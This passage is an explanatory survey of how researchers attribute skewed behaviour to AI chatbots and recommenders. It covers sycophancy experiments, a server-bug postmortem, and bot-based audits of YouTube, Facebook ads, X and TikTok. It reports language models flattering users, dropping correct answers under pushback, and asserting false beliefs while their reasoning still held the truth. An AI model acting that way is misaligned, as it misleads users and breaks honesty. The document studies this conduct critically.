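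Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than changing the model. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested one model on the same items under three framings. On the topics where the model was sycophantic, it agreed with the user 93% of the time with a casual, friendly framing, 5% with no persona, and 2% when instructed to answer as an honest expert. Prompts can also affect political slant, though less strongly. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, users see a left-leaning slant in several popular models, but a small change to the prompt moves many of them toward a more neutral stance.

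As in the Grok case, a large prompt effect does not rule out the weights as a cause, because another model might not respond to the same framing. A fuller test is to run each model under each prompt and check whether the prompt's effect depends on the model.

A live search can return different pages an hour later, so the tester should also save the documents from the original request and give the same ones to both versions, or switch search off in both.

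### When the servers are at fault

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. From the outside, this looked like a change of model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic blamed three bugs in the serving layer and denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Starting August 5, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. The second bug could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

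Replaying requests through different providers would have suggested that the servers were at fault. Google Cloud also offered Sonnet 4, but the first bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests there. Replaying requests through one account could have misled a tester because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Twenty replies from one session might all have come from a faulty server, or none might have, and the replies would have looked consistent either way.

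Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there anyway. A replay is therefore informative about a fault like this only if it runs on the servers that real users reach. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

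A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt to make replies less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the line hurt the quality of the code, and the company removed it four days later. The weights were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The line affected three different models, and when several models get worse on the same day, the cause is more likely to be something they share.

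### Changing what the user says

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) established many of the sycophancy tests still in use. In one, the experimenter asks a factual question and then challenges the model's answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" Models often abandoned correct answers. To see how much of the switching is chance, a tester can ask the question a second time without the challenge.

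Political tests vary the slant of the question instead. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults, including stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's anger. Under OpenAI's standard, a reply may match the user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should not depend on the question's slant.

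Replies to neutral and mildly slanted questions came close to that standard. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which averaged 0.138. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on the mix of users, because most people aren't asking about politics. If political questions made up 1% of traffic, an overall rate just under 0.01% could mean bias in nearly 1% of political replies.

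The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of a question's slant, because what the question asks often changes too. In one published set, the neutral version asks whether young mothers are happy, while the mildly conservative one asks why the media opposes women having children young and what women should do. The conservative version invites advice and criticism of the media whatever the user's politics. Comparing the two sides also assumes that their charged questions are equally charged, which is hard to establish. A tighter design would keep the question word for word and change only a preceding sentence about the user's politics, though it would sound less like real use. OpenAI also left out web search, so the results don't cover slant from retrieved pages.

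Scores can also depend on the grader. To check the Claude graders in its test of even-handedness, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The Claude and GPT-5 scores differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

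### Changing what the system knows about the user

These tests put the user's opinion into the prompt. Many chatbots also carry over information from earlier chats. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real people's chats to test how this affects advice. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask. They averaged about 90 queries each, in a single continuous conversation.

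Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice on 10 situations adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all 10, the forum's users had judged that the poster had. The researchers counted a reply as *agreement sycophancy* if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

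Each model answered with no context and with each of three kinds of context. The first was a synthetic history of unrelated chats about facts and writing tasks, matched in length to a participant's real history. The second was the participant's real history. The third was a *memory profile*, a summary of the participant that a model had extracted from the real history. The table gives each model's sycophancy rate without context and the change, in percentage points, with a real history or a profile.

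| Model | No context | With a real history | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from excusing the user in 30% of its replies to about 75%. GPT 4.1 Mini rose by fewer points, but it started at 73% and could rise by only 27. The profile removed about 60% of its critical replies, compared with 64% of Gemini's. The changes for both models come from a regression with separate terms for men and for liberals, so they strictly describe participants who were neither, but none of those terms was significant.

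The profile condition gave the model both facts about the person and an instruction to personalize its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile, or an empty one, would help separate their effects.

The synthetic histories are the most useful part of the study for attribution. They contained nothing about any participant, yet they raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Real histories raised it by 25, 12 and 4 points. A long conversation on any subject was therefore enough to produce much of the effect, and perhaps all of it in GPT 4.1 Mini. An experimenter who had compared only real histories with no history would have concluded that these models were adapting to their users.

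The split into 15 and 10 points is only approximate for Llama. The model produced gibberish with some histories, and the team had to drop 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones, so the two figures come from different selections of histories. The synthetic chats weren't about any real person, but they also differed from the real chats in topic and style.

The real histories all came from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, and the team replayed them to the other four models. Claude's context therefore included two weeks of another model's replies presented as its own, and that model was the most sycophantic of the five without context. Some of the effect on Claude may come from those replies rather than from the student. The students might also have asked Claude different things. Jain and colleagues removed exchanges that mentioned GPT or ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that histories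 collected with other models might have given different results.

In a second test, a model's knowledge of the user's politics did matter. Participants rated how closely pairs of explanations of 10 political topics matched their own views, without knowing which one a model had written using their chat history. On average, the history made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. But the better a model could guess a person's politics from their chats, the closer its explanations came to that person's views. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had a very accurate understanding of the person's politics than when it had none. Participants rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often their ratings would differ if neither explanation used their history.

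### What "caused by the user" means

When a user suggests a wrong answer and a model switches to it, the model seems to be trying to please the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this by varying the source of the suggestion. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly and added one sentence in favor of a wrong option. Depending on the version, the suggestion was the user's own belief or came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

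All four models in the test, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, followed false claims from sources other than the user. They followed the user more often than they followed an unnamed friend, but they followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's option.

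The team also varied the audience. The prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader checking for accuracy would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instruction, the team asked them who would see the answer and gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is largely a fault in *in-context updating*, the ordinary process by which a model revises an answer when new information arrives, in which the model gives an unsupported remark too much weight.

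If that is right, making a model less sycophantic may also make it harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, so Opus looks much better. When the suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted 27% of them and Sonnet 98%, and half of all the source's suggestions were correct.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected prompts on which each model had given in to the user, and estimated how much the removal of each weight would discourage those answers. If *ℓ* is the loss on a sycophantic answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, then setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by approximately

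$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and its general abilities stayed close to normal. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect.

No prompt used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source, but the pruned models still responded less to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. In Llama, a correct statement from a reliable source moved the model toward the right answer about half as far as before pruning, measured in log-odds. The effect of a user's false statement fell by only about a third, so pruning weakened useful corrections more than it weakened sycophancy. Pruning weakened sycophancy more in Qwen, where the effect of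 users' false statements fell by more than 40% and the effect of useful corrections fell by a quarter. When the team chose weights again using only prompts with claims from outside sources, 30% to 39% of the weights were the same as before.

A wrong answer that follows a user's suggestion is in one sense caused by the user, since the model would have answered differently without the suggestion. But the same suggestion could have had more effect coming from a textbook, so the answer need not depend on who the user is or on any wish to please them. It also depends on the model. In the comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, every suggestion contradicted the model's first answer. The 57-point gap between the two models therefore appears only when somebody makes a suggestion, which makes it an interaction in the same sense as in the split of rates and shares. "Triggered by the user's words" is a more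 accurate label than "caused by the user", and it leaves open how much of the skew to attribute to the model.

This argument applies to sycophancy about facts, but pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on advice that takes the user's side, which is the behavior Jain and colleagues measured.

### Conversations that wear a model down

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believes something false and argues for it for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. On 100 questions with a false assumption built in, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro had collapsed on 51% and 97% at the same points. Both models collapsed less often when the user's belief was a stereotype about a group of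 people. By the end, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 20% of those questions and Gemini on 62%.

A cumulative rate like this can't fall, so its rise doesn't by itself show that continued pressure makes a model more likely to collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on 42 of the 100 false assumptions in the first five turns, but on only 2 of the remaining 28 in the last five. Perhaps it collapsed early on the assumptions where it was most likely to.

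Tang and colleagues also read the visible reasoning of the models that show it. In at least half of the collapses, and in up to 89% for one model, the reasoning still contained the correct position while the reply gave in. They take this as evidence that the models chose to please the user, which seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that the audience made no difference. Emotional appeals seem to support Tang's reading. They preceded a weaker reply in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic, and a model that was only weighing evidence shouldn't be moved by a user's feelings. But the "logical" tactics were all fallacies, which a careful model ought to reject, and the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. The two studies may also describe different things, since one tested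 a single unsupported sentence and the other tested 24 rounds of pleading. Nobody has yet run the private-grader test over that many rounds.

Other studies disagree about whether more turns make sycophancy worse. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that 7.0% of replies were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.5% in single exchanges. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examined the reasoning of models that can read images, found less sycophancy under multi-turn pressure on all but one dataset. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that many tests count sympathy for a user's feelings as giving in. They scored accuracy and support separately in 500 scenarios and found that leading models either drifted into sycophancy or became cold and robotic.

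### Branching a conversation to isolate the loop

An interaction loop can work in two ways. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, which the model rereads before writing the next one, and they also affect what the user says next. A tester can isolate the first route by *branching* a recorded conversation, which means replacing one or more of the chatbot's earlier replies, then feeding in the user's later messages unchanged and letting the model answer them again.

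Li and colleagues did this with 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the change turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Scores for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.149. Coding scores also fell overall, perhaps because the earlier replies had contained usable drafts.

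Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the conversation, so the team repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of each original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, this had almost the same effect as the single word. To account for random variation between replays, they also compared replays with one edited reply to replays with no edits in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average. Of 219 such edits, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 left it unchanged.

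These scores measure success at a task, but the method works for any behavior a tester can score. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. A Llama model was more likely to be sycophantic if its previous answer had been sycophantic, and more likely to refuse to answer if it had just refused. The tendency to make up facts carried over much less. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that, for models that answer questions about videos, deleting their earlier replies raised accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, and inserting wrong replies biased later answers.

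Measuring the second route, through the user, requires a user who can react. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 40% of final replies when a tester replays conversations unedited, in 25% when the tester neutralizes the earlier replies but keeps the user's recorded messages, and in 15% when users respond afresh to the neutral replies. The model's reading of its own earlier replies accounts for the first 15 points of the drop, and changes in users' behavior account for the other 10. The middle condition is somewhat artificial, because a recorded "thanks, that makes me feel much better" reads oddly after "Acknowledged". Neutral replies that still address the user's point would reduce the problem.

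Tang and colleagues have data on the second route. Their simulated user produced a 50% collapse rate in DeepSeek V4 Pro within five turns, while fixed scripts from an older test, which don't change in response to the model's replies, produced 20%. That gap also reflects the simulated user's wider range of tactics. When they limited it to the scripts' four strategies, the rate was 33%. The remaining 13-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of reacting to the model, although with 100 questions it is only about twice its standard error.

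The user in that experiment was another language model, and language models can be poor predictors of how people react. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also ran their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real users did, but they raised different topics, varied much less from one another, and developed their conversations differently.

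## Auditing a recommender with automated accounts

A recommender is harder to test than a chatbot. Anyone can send the same prompt to two chatbots, but a recommender's input is a person's whole history on the platform, and only the company can run that history through a different model. Without the company's help, outsiders can still record the browsing of volunteers, create accounts and control what those accounts do, or buy ads and see who receives them.

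### Panels and scripted accounts

A panel study records which web pages a group of people visit, often for months. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) reviews what panels have found on YouTube. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as the months passed or as a session went on, and those who watched them tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. These findings point to the viewers' own tastes. But a panel does not record what YouTube offered people, so it would miss any extreme videos that YouTube kept offering to people who ignored them. It also does not show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

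In a scripted audit, the auditor creates automated accounts, often called sock puppets, has each one watch a fixed list of videos, and records what the platform recommends next. One of the largest, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), trained 100,000 accounts in five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its own group for 30 seconds apiece. The software then saved the account's homepage and followed a trail of "up next" videos, the ones YouTube lines up to play automatically. The team placed each video on a scale from −1 to +1 by looking at who had tweeted it and comparing how many prominent figures on the left and on the right those people followed.

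Homepage recommendations tended to match the ideology each account was trained on. The first recommended video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts. Following recommendations for 20 videos barely changed how extreme the matching videos were, with the average moving from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. Videos from channels on published lists of extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic sources rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one such video, close to the one-third that a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce.

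Whether these results show amplification depends on what a user would have watched without the recommendations. The very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, and 48% of the first eight videos on their homepages were also very right. That is a smaller share than for a person who would have kept watching only such videos, but a larger one than for someone who would have drifted back to 20%. The audit can't make this comparison because sock puppets don't choose videos for themselves. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always followed the recommendations and that they had no data on what real users click.

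### Copying a real viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison by starting from real people. They used a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew runs of 120 consecutive videos and sorted the runs by the kind of news in the first 60. They then chose 125 runs, which they call focal users. Of these, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from light, medium or heavy viewers of far-right channels. Far-right runs made up about 1% of the sample, so a random draw would have included almost none.

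For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the first 60 videos from that user's history in the same order, for times proportional to the user's own viewing times. The four accounts should therefore have looked identical to YouTube. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history. The other three were *counterfactual bots*, automated accounts that first copy a real user's history and then follow a fixed rule. The team repeated this procedure between two and three times per focal user on average, because YouTube does not give identical recommendations to identical accounts.

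Each video got the partisan score of its channel. Scores average zero, with positive numbers to the right, and have a standard deviation of 0.08. A far-right video is one that scores above 0.16. The team then defined the user's preference as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

A positive value means that the real person went on to watch videos further to the right than the rule-following bot did. To see how this gap varied, the team fitted the regression

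$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}} = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 n_C + \beta_3 n_R + \beta_4 n_{fR}$$

where *t* is the step in the second phase and the three counts are the center, right and far-right videos among the first 60.

| Rule | How the bot chose its next video | α | Added per far-right video in the copied history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | First video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | Any of the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
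| Random homepage | Any of the top 15 on the homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

All three values of α are positive, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has a moderating effect. But α is an intercept. In the equation as written, it is the predicted gap for someone with no center, right or far-right videos in the copied history, which describes hardly anyone in the sample. The last column is more informative, showing that 20 more far-right videos in the first 60 widen the up-next gap by about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Heavy far-right viewers therefore account for most of the moderation, while for centrists the real person and the bots ended up close together. The gap did not grow or shrink with the number of steps, so the bots show no sign of drifting toward extremes.

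The same data help explain why people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. Panel data could not show whether the viewers' interest had grown or YouTube had overreacted to the burst. After such bursts, real people mostly went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots that had copied them, so overreaction by YouTube is unlikely to be the main reason.

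A second experiment measured YouTube's *forgetting time*, or how long its recommendations continue to reflect a taste that a viewer has dropped. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, its sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 made no difference to the sidebar but slowed the homepage further. Forgetting time measures how fast recommendations follow a change in behavior, not how hard the change is to make, since the bot ignored every far-right video it was offered during the switch and a person might not.

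### What the preference term contains

The four bots had identical histories at video 60, so history cannot explain why their paths differed afterward. The team also sorted viewers using only their first 60 videos. If some viewers had been watching more far-right content than usual only temporarily, their later viewing would have returned toward normal and narrowed the gap.

Calling the gap "preference" is harder to defend, because the real person chose those later videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Haroon and colleagues cite a 2018 figure that over 70% of what people watch on YouTube comes from recommendations. The control bot therefore replays choices a person made while seeing recommendations, and the other three bots use a rule to choose from recommendations, so none of the four shows what a person would watch without them.

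Suppose YouTube always offers someone 20 videos, one of them extreme, and the person always picks that one. A bot choosing at random watches an extreme video one time in 20, so the preference term is large and the recommender seems to have a moderating effect. But the recommender supplied every extreme video the person saw. Without it, the person might have searched for the same material or might never have come across it.

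The term may also include the effect of an older feedback loop. Someone whose taste for far-right channels grew out of recommendations in 2018 would enter the study in 2022 with that taste already formed, and the subtraction would attribute all of it to the user. In terms of the accounting identity, the experiment takes the current user mix as given and doesn't measure what produced it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues recognize that preferences and the platform shape each other. Their case for putting preferences first also rests on other evidence, such as the overlap between what people watch on YouTube and what they read elsewhere. They also cite research on the shutdown of the social network Parler, which found that its users replaced the conspiratorial content they had lost with similar content from other sites. This makes it plausible that the demand would survive without YouTube, but it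 doesn't show where the demand came from.

Nobody uses YouTube by accepting every recommendation. The paper's narrower claim, that "relying exclusively on the YouTube recommender results in less partisan consumption," is accurate. It would be useful to add a bot that always picks the most partisan video recommended. If real far-right viewers' consumption was more partisan than that bot's, they must have been finding videos outside the recommendations. If it was less partisan, the recommendations would have been enough to supply it.

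A less partisan score can also mean less political content. The score averages over every video from a rated channel, so a bot that drifted from far-right commentary to cooking videos would count as having become more moderate.

Another limit is that the panel covers only desktop viewing. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 and said this cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%, so the results are weak evidence about earlier years, when the worst stories of radicalization appeared. The bots ran in early 2023 on histories from 2021 and 2022. Control bots therefore watched older videos, some from the months before the 2022 midterm elections, while rule-following bots watched whatever YouTube was recommending in 2023, and a quieter political season could account for part of the gap. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or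 three days. The team left out the 20% of videos that had no score, then repeated the analysis with estimated scores. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and for heavy far-right viewers whose bots also subscribed to their favorite channels.

### Advertising, where a third party chooses too

When a job ad reaches mostly men, the advertiser may have targeted men, men may have responded to it more, or the platform may have predicted that they would. An auditor who buys the ad controls its targeting directly. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to see what skew remained when they held the advertiser's choices fixed.

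Facebook lets an advertiser choose an audience, then holds an auction for each ad space shown to someone in that audience. The ad with the highest total value wins. This value combines the bid with Facebook's estimates of how people will respond to the ad and how relevant it is to that user. Ali and colleagues ran groups of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the ad. The people who saw a bodybuilding ad were over 75% men on average, while those who saw a cosmetics ad were over 90% women. When the researchers added and removed parts of each ad, they found that the picture accounted for most of the difference in who saw it.

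Budget also affected who saw an ad. The same ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low daily budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because advertisers compete harder for women and a small bidder loses those auctions. Other advertisers' demand can produce this skew even if Facebook's predictions about the ad's content play no part, so the team kept budgets equal in all the other tests.

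To separate Facebook's predictions from users' reactions, the team took images with stereotypical appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent. People saw only a blank white square in each ad, but the image data were still in the file. When the ads were aimed at all US adults, those with invisible "male" images reached audiences that were 58% men, compared with 44% for those with invisible "female" images. Users couldn't see any difference between the ads, so Facebook's software must have been using the image data to decide who saw them. In another test, the team swapped the pictures of two running ads after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the ads' audiences had switched too, though men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

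Real job listings showed the same pattern. With identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. Facebook reports the location of an ad's audience but not its race, so the team built the audience from North Carolina voter records. It took white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another so that it could infer race from location. About a tenth of the ads went to people outside those markets, whose race remained unknown.

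Ali and colleagues call the result skew, leave open whether it is illegal discrimination, and don't claim that all lumber ads are skewed in the same way. Their method attributes the skew to the platform's delivery as a whole. The classifier used in delivery presumably learned what appeals to men from earlier users' clicks on other ads. The invisible pictures rule out reactions to this ad as a cause of the skew, but they leave in the influence of past reactions, much as the copied histories did on YouTube.

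### After the fix

In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to adjust bids on housing ads automatically so that the audience better matches the eligible population. It later extended the system to job and credit ads, but not to education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired ads for a for-profit college with ads for a public one that was also easy to get into and also offered online degrees. For-profit colleges enroll a larger share of Black students, and the audit tested whether Meta would reproduce that pattern when the advertised opportunities were equivalent. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ads reached relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of three pairs. The skew was larger with pictures like those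 the colleges actually use.

A follow-up audit by Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, compared ad delivery with and without Meta's mitigation system. The audit used 36 pairs of identical ads for things like hair products and golf, and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which triggers the system. Meta measures skew as the share of an ad's views that would have to move between groups to match the baseline. In all 18 pairs measured by race, that share was above 10% for the ad without the system and below 10% for the ad with it.

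The auditors could not see Meta's baseline, however, and estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on, so those ads were bound to look close to it. Comparing the hair-product ad's audiences with and without the system avoids this problem. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black when it was declared a housing ad. When it was declared a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, so the voluntary version of the system changed the audience much less. On average, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less with the system on.

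### Bots on X and TikTok

Researchers ran more scripted audits around the 2024 US election. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts on X from October 2 to November 19 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning outlets and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced set, and 30 followed nobody. The team studied posts from accounts that the bots did not follow. A chronological feed offers no baseline for such posts, so they used the balanced accounts as the baseline. If a politician's posts appear with a weight of 4 per thousand in balanced feeds and 9 in left-leaning feeds, the amplification is (9 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1, or 100%.

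By this measure, X showed both sides more of their own camp and less of the other. The bots never liked or clicked anything, because Ye and colleagues wanted to measure the system before any interaction loop began. Their result therefore describes how X responds to a list of followed accounts, and the skew an active user sees may be larger or smaller.

X showed a right-leaning feed to accounts that followed nobody. Haroon and colleagues had found something similar on YouTube, where accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video got homepages that leaned heavily right. A new account's feed probably depends on what is popular, which depends on who uses the platform and what they engage with. The lean on X could therefore come from a multiplier that someone at the company had set, a model that learned from past engagement, or an unusually active right-wing user base, so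 it doesn't by itself show that the company is to blame.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, went further in trying to rule out explanations. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones with faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok's For You feed served. The 323 successful runs, out of 567, yielded over 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side, mainly because TikTok showed them attacks on their own party at a higher rate (14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts).

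To test whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular, the team built 48 models of a feed driven only by public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. This weakens the popularity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TikTok also has private data, and a video's public counts may be a poor guide to how long people watch it.

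The two groups of bots may also have been trained differently. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have treated one group of bots as followers of officials and the other as members of a lively online community. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility and say they cannot determine the mechanism. They also studied accounts only during their first week.

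A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), used 68 accounts run by language models, which could judge each video and react to it. On US politics, the feeds drifted toward videos labeled as taking the "oppose" stance, in contrast to earlier findings of a push to the right. The paper suggests that events in the US may be the reason. If so, a skew measured during one campaign may partly reflect what people were posting at the time.

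All these audits lack a list of what else the recommender might have shown. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms log, with each item shown, another item the system could have shown instead and the relative probability of the two. Because the system chose between the two partly at random, an analyst could estimate the effect of showing one kind of item rather than the other, even if hidden traits of the user had influenced which two items were candidates. Companies could often reconstruct such pairs by replaying their own systems, without new contact with users. Outsiders can't, and their closest substitute is an experiment that randomizes real users.

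### A checklist for reading an audit

- What is the baseline? An even split, a balanced account and a real person's next 60 videos can make the same feed look slanted, neutral or moderating.
- Which cause did the auditor vary, and what else changed with it? Training two groups of bots on different channels changes the politics, but it may also change the style, the popularity and the kind of creator.
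- Did the platform learn what the auditor meant to teach it? *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts and then checked about 60 recommendations for each, collecting them in a way that avoided playing the videos and so teaching TikTok something new.
- Do the accounts behave like users? Most earlier TikTok audits ran on the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which tested the phone app. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of real TikTok data in which likes and follows led to the most personalized content, so bots that only watch may get a weaker version of the feed.
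- How much is missing? In the TikTok election audit, 43% of runs failed, and only about 26% of recommendations had the transcripts needed to classify them.
- How much do identical accounts differ? Without several copies of each account, an auditor can't tell a skew from the platform's own randomness.
- Can anyone repeat it? YouTube has closed the data access that many early audits relied on, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes, and TikTok's bot detection stopped Ibrahim and colleagues from collecting data after November 11, 2024.

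## Randomized experiments on live feeds

In a randomized experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a feed and later compares the two groups. The experiment uses real people because bots can record what a recommender offers but have no tastes to act on or opinions to change.

The lottery takes care of the user mix. Let $r_k^1$ be the rate of some outcome among users of kind *k* on one feed, and $r_k^0$ the rate on the other. In a large enough experiment, each kind of user makes up nearly the same share $s_k$ of both groups, so the accounting identity gives

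$$R^1 - R^0 = \sum_k s_k \,(r_k^1 - r_k^0)$$

Randomly assigning users to feeds balances the kinds of user in each group, which removes the mix effect and the interaction and leaves only a rate effect. The balance extends to traits nobody recorded, such as enjoying arguments, so any remaining difference between the groups must come from the feed or from chance. The groups can still become unbalanced if one feed drives more people out of the study than the other.

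### Twitter's holdback group

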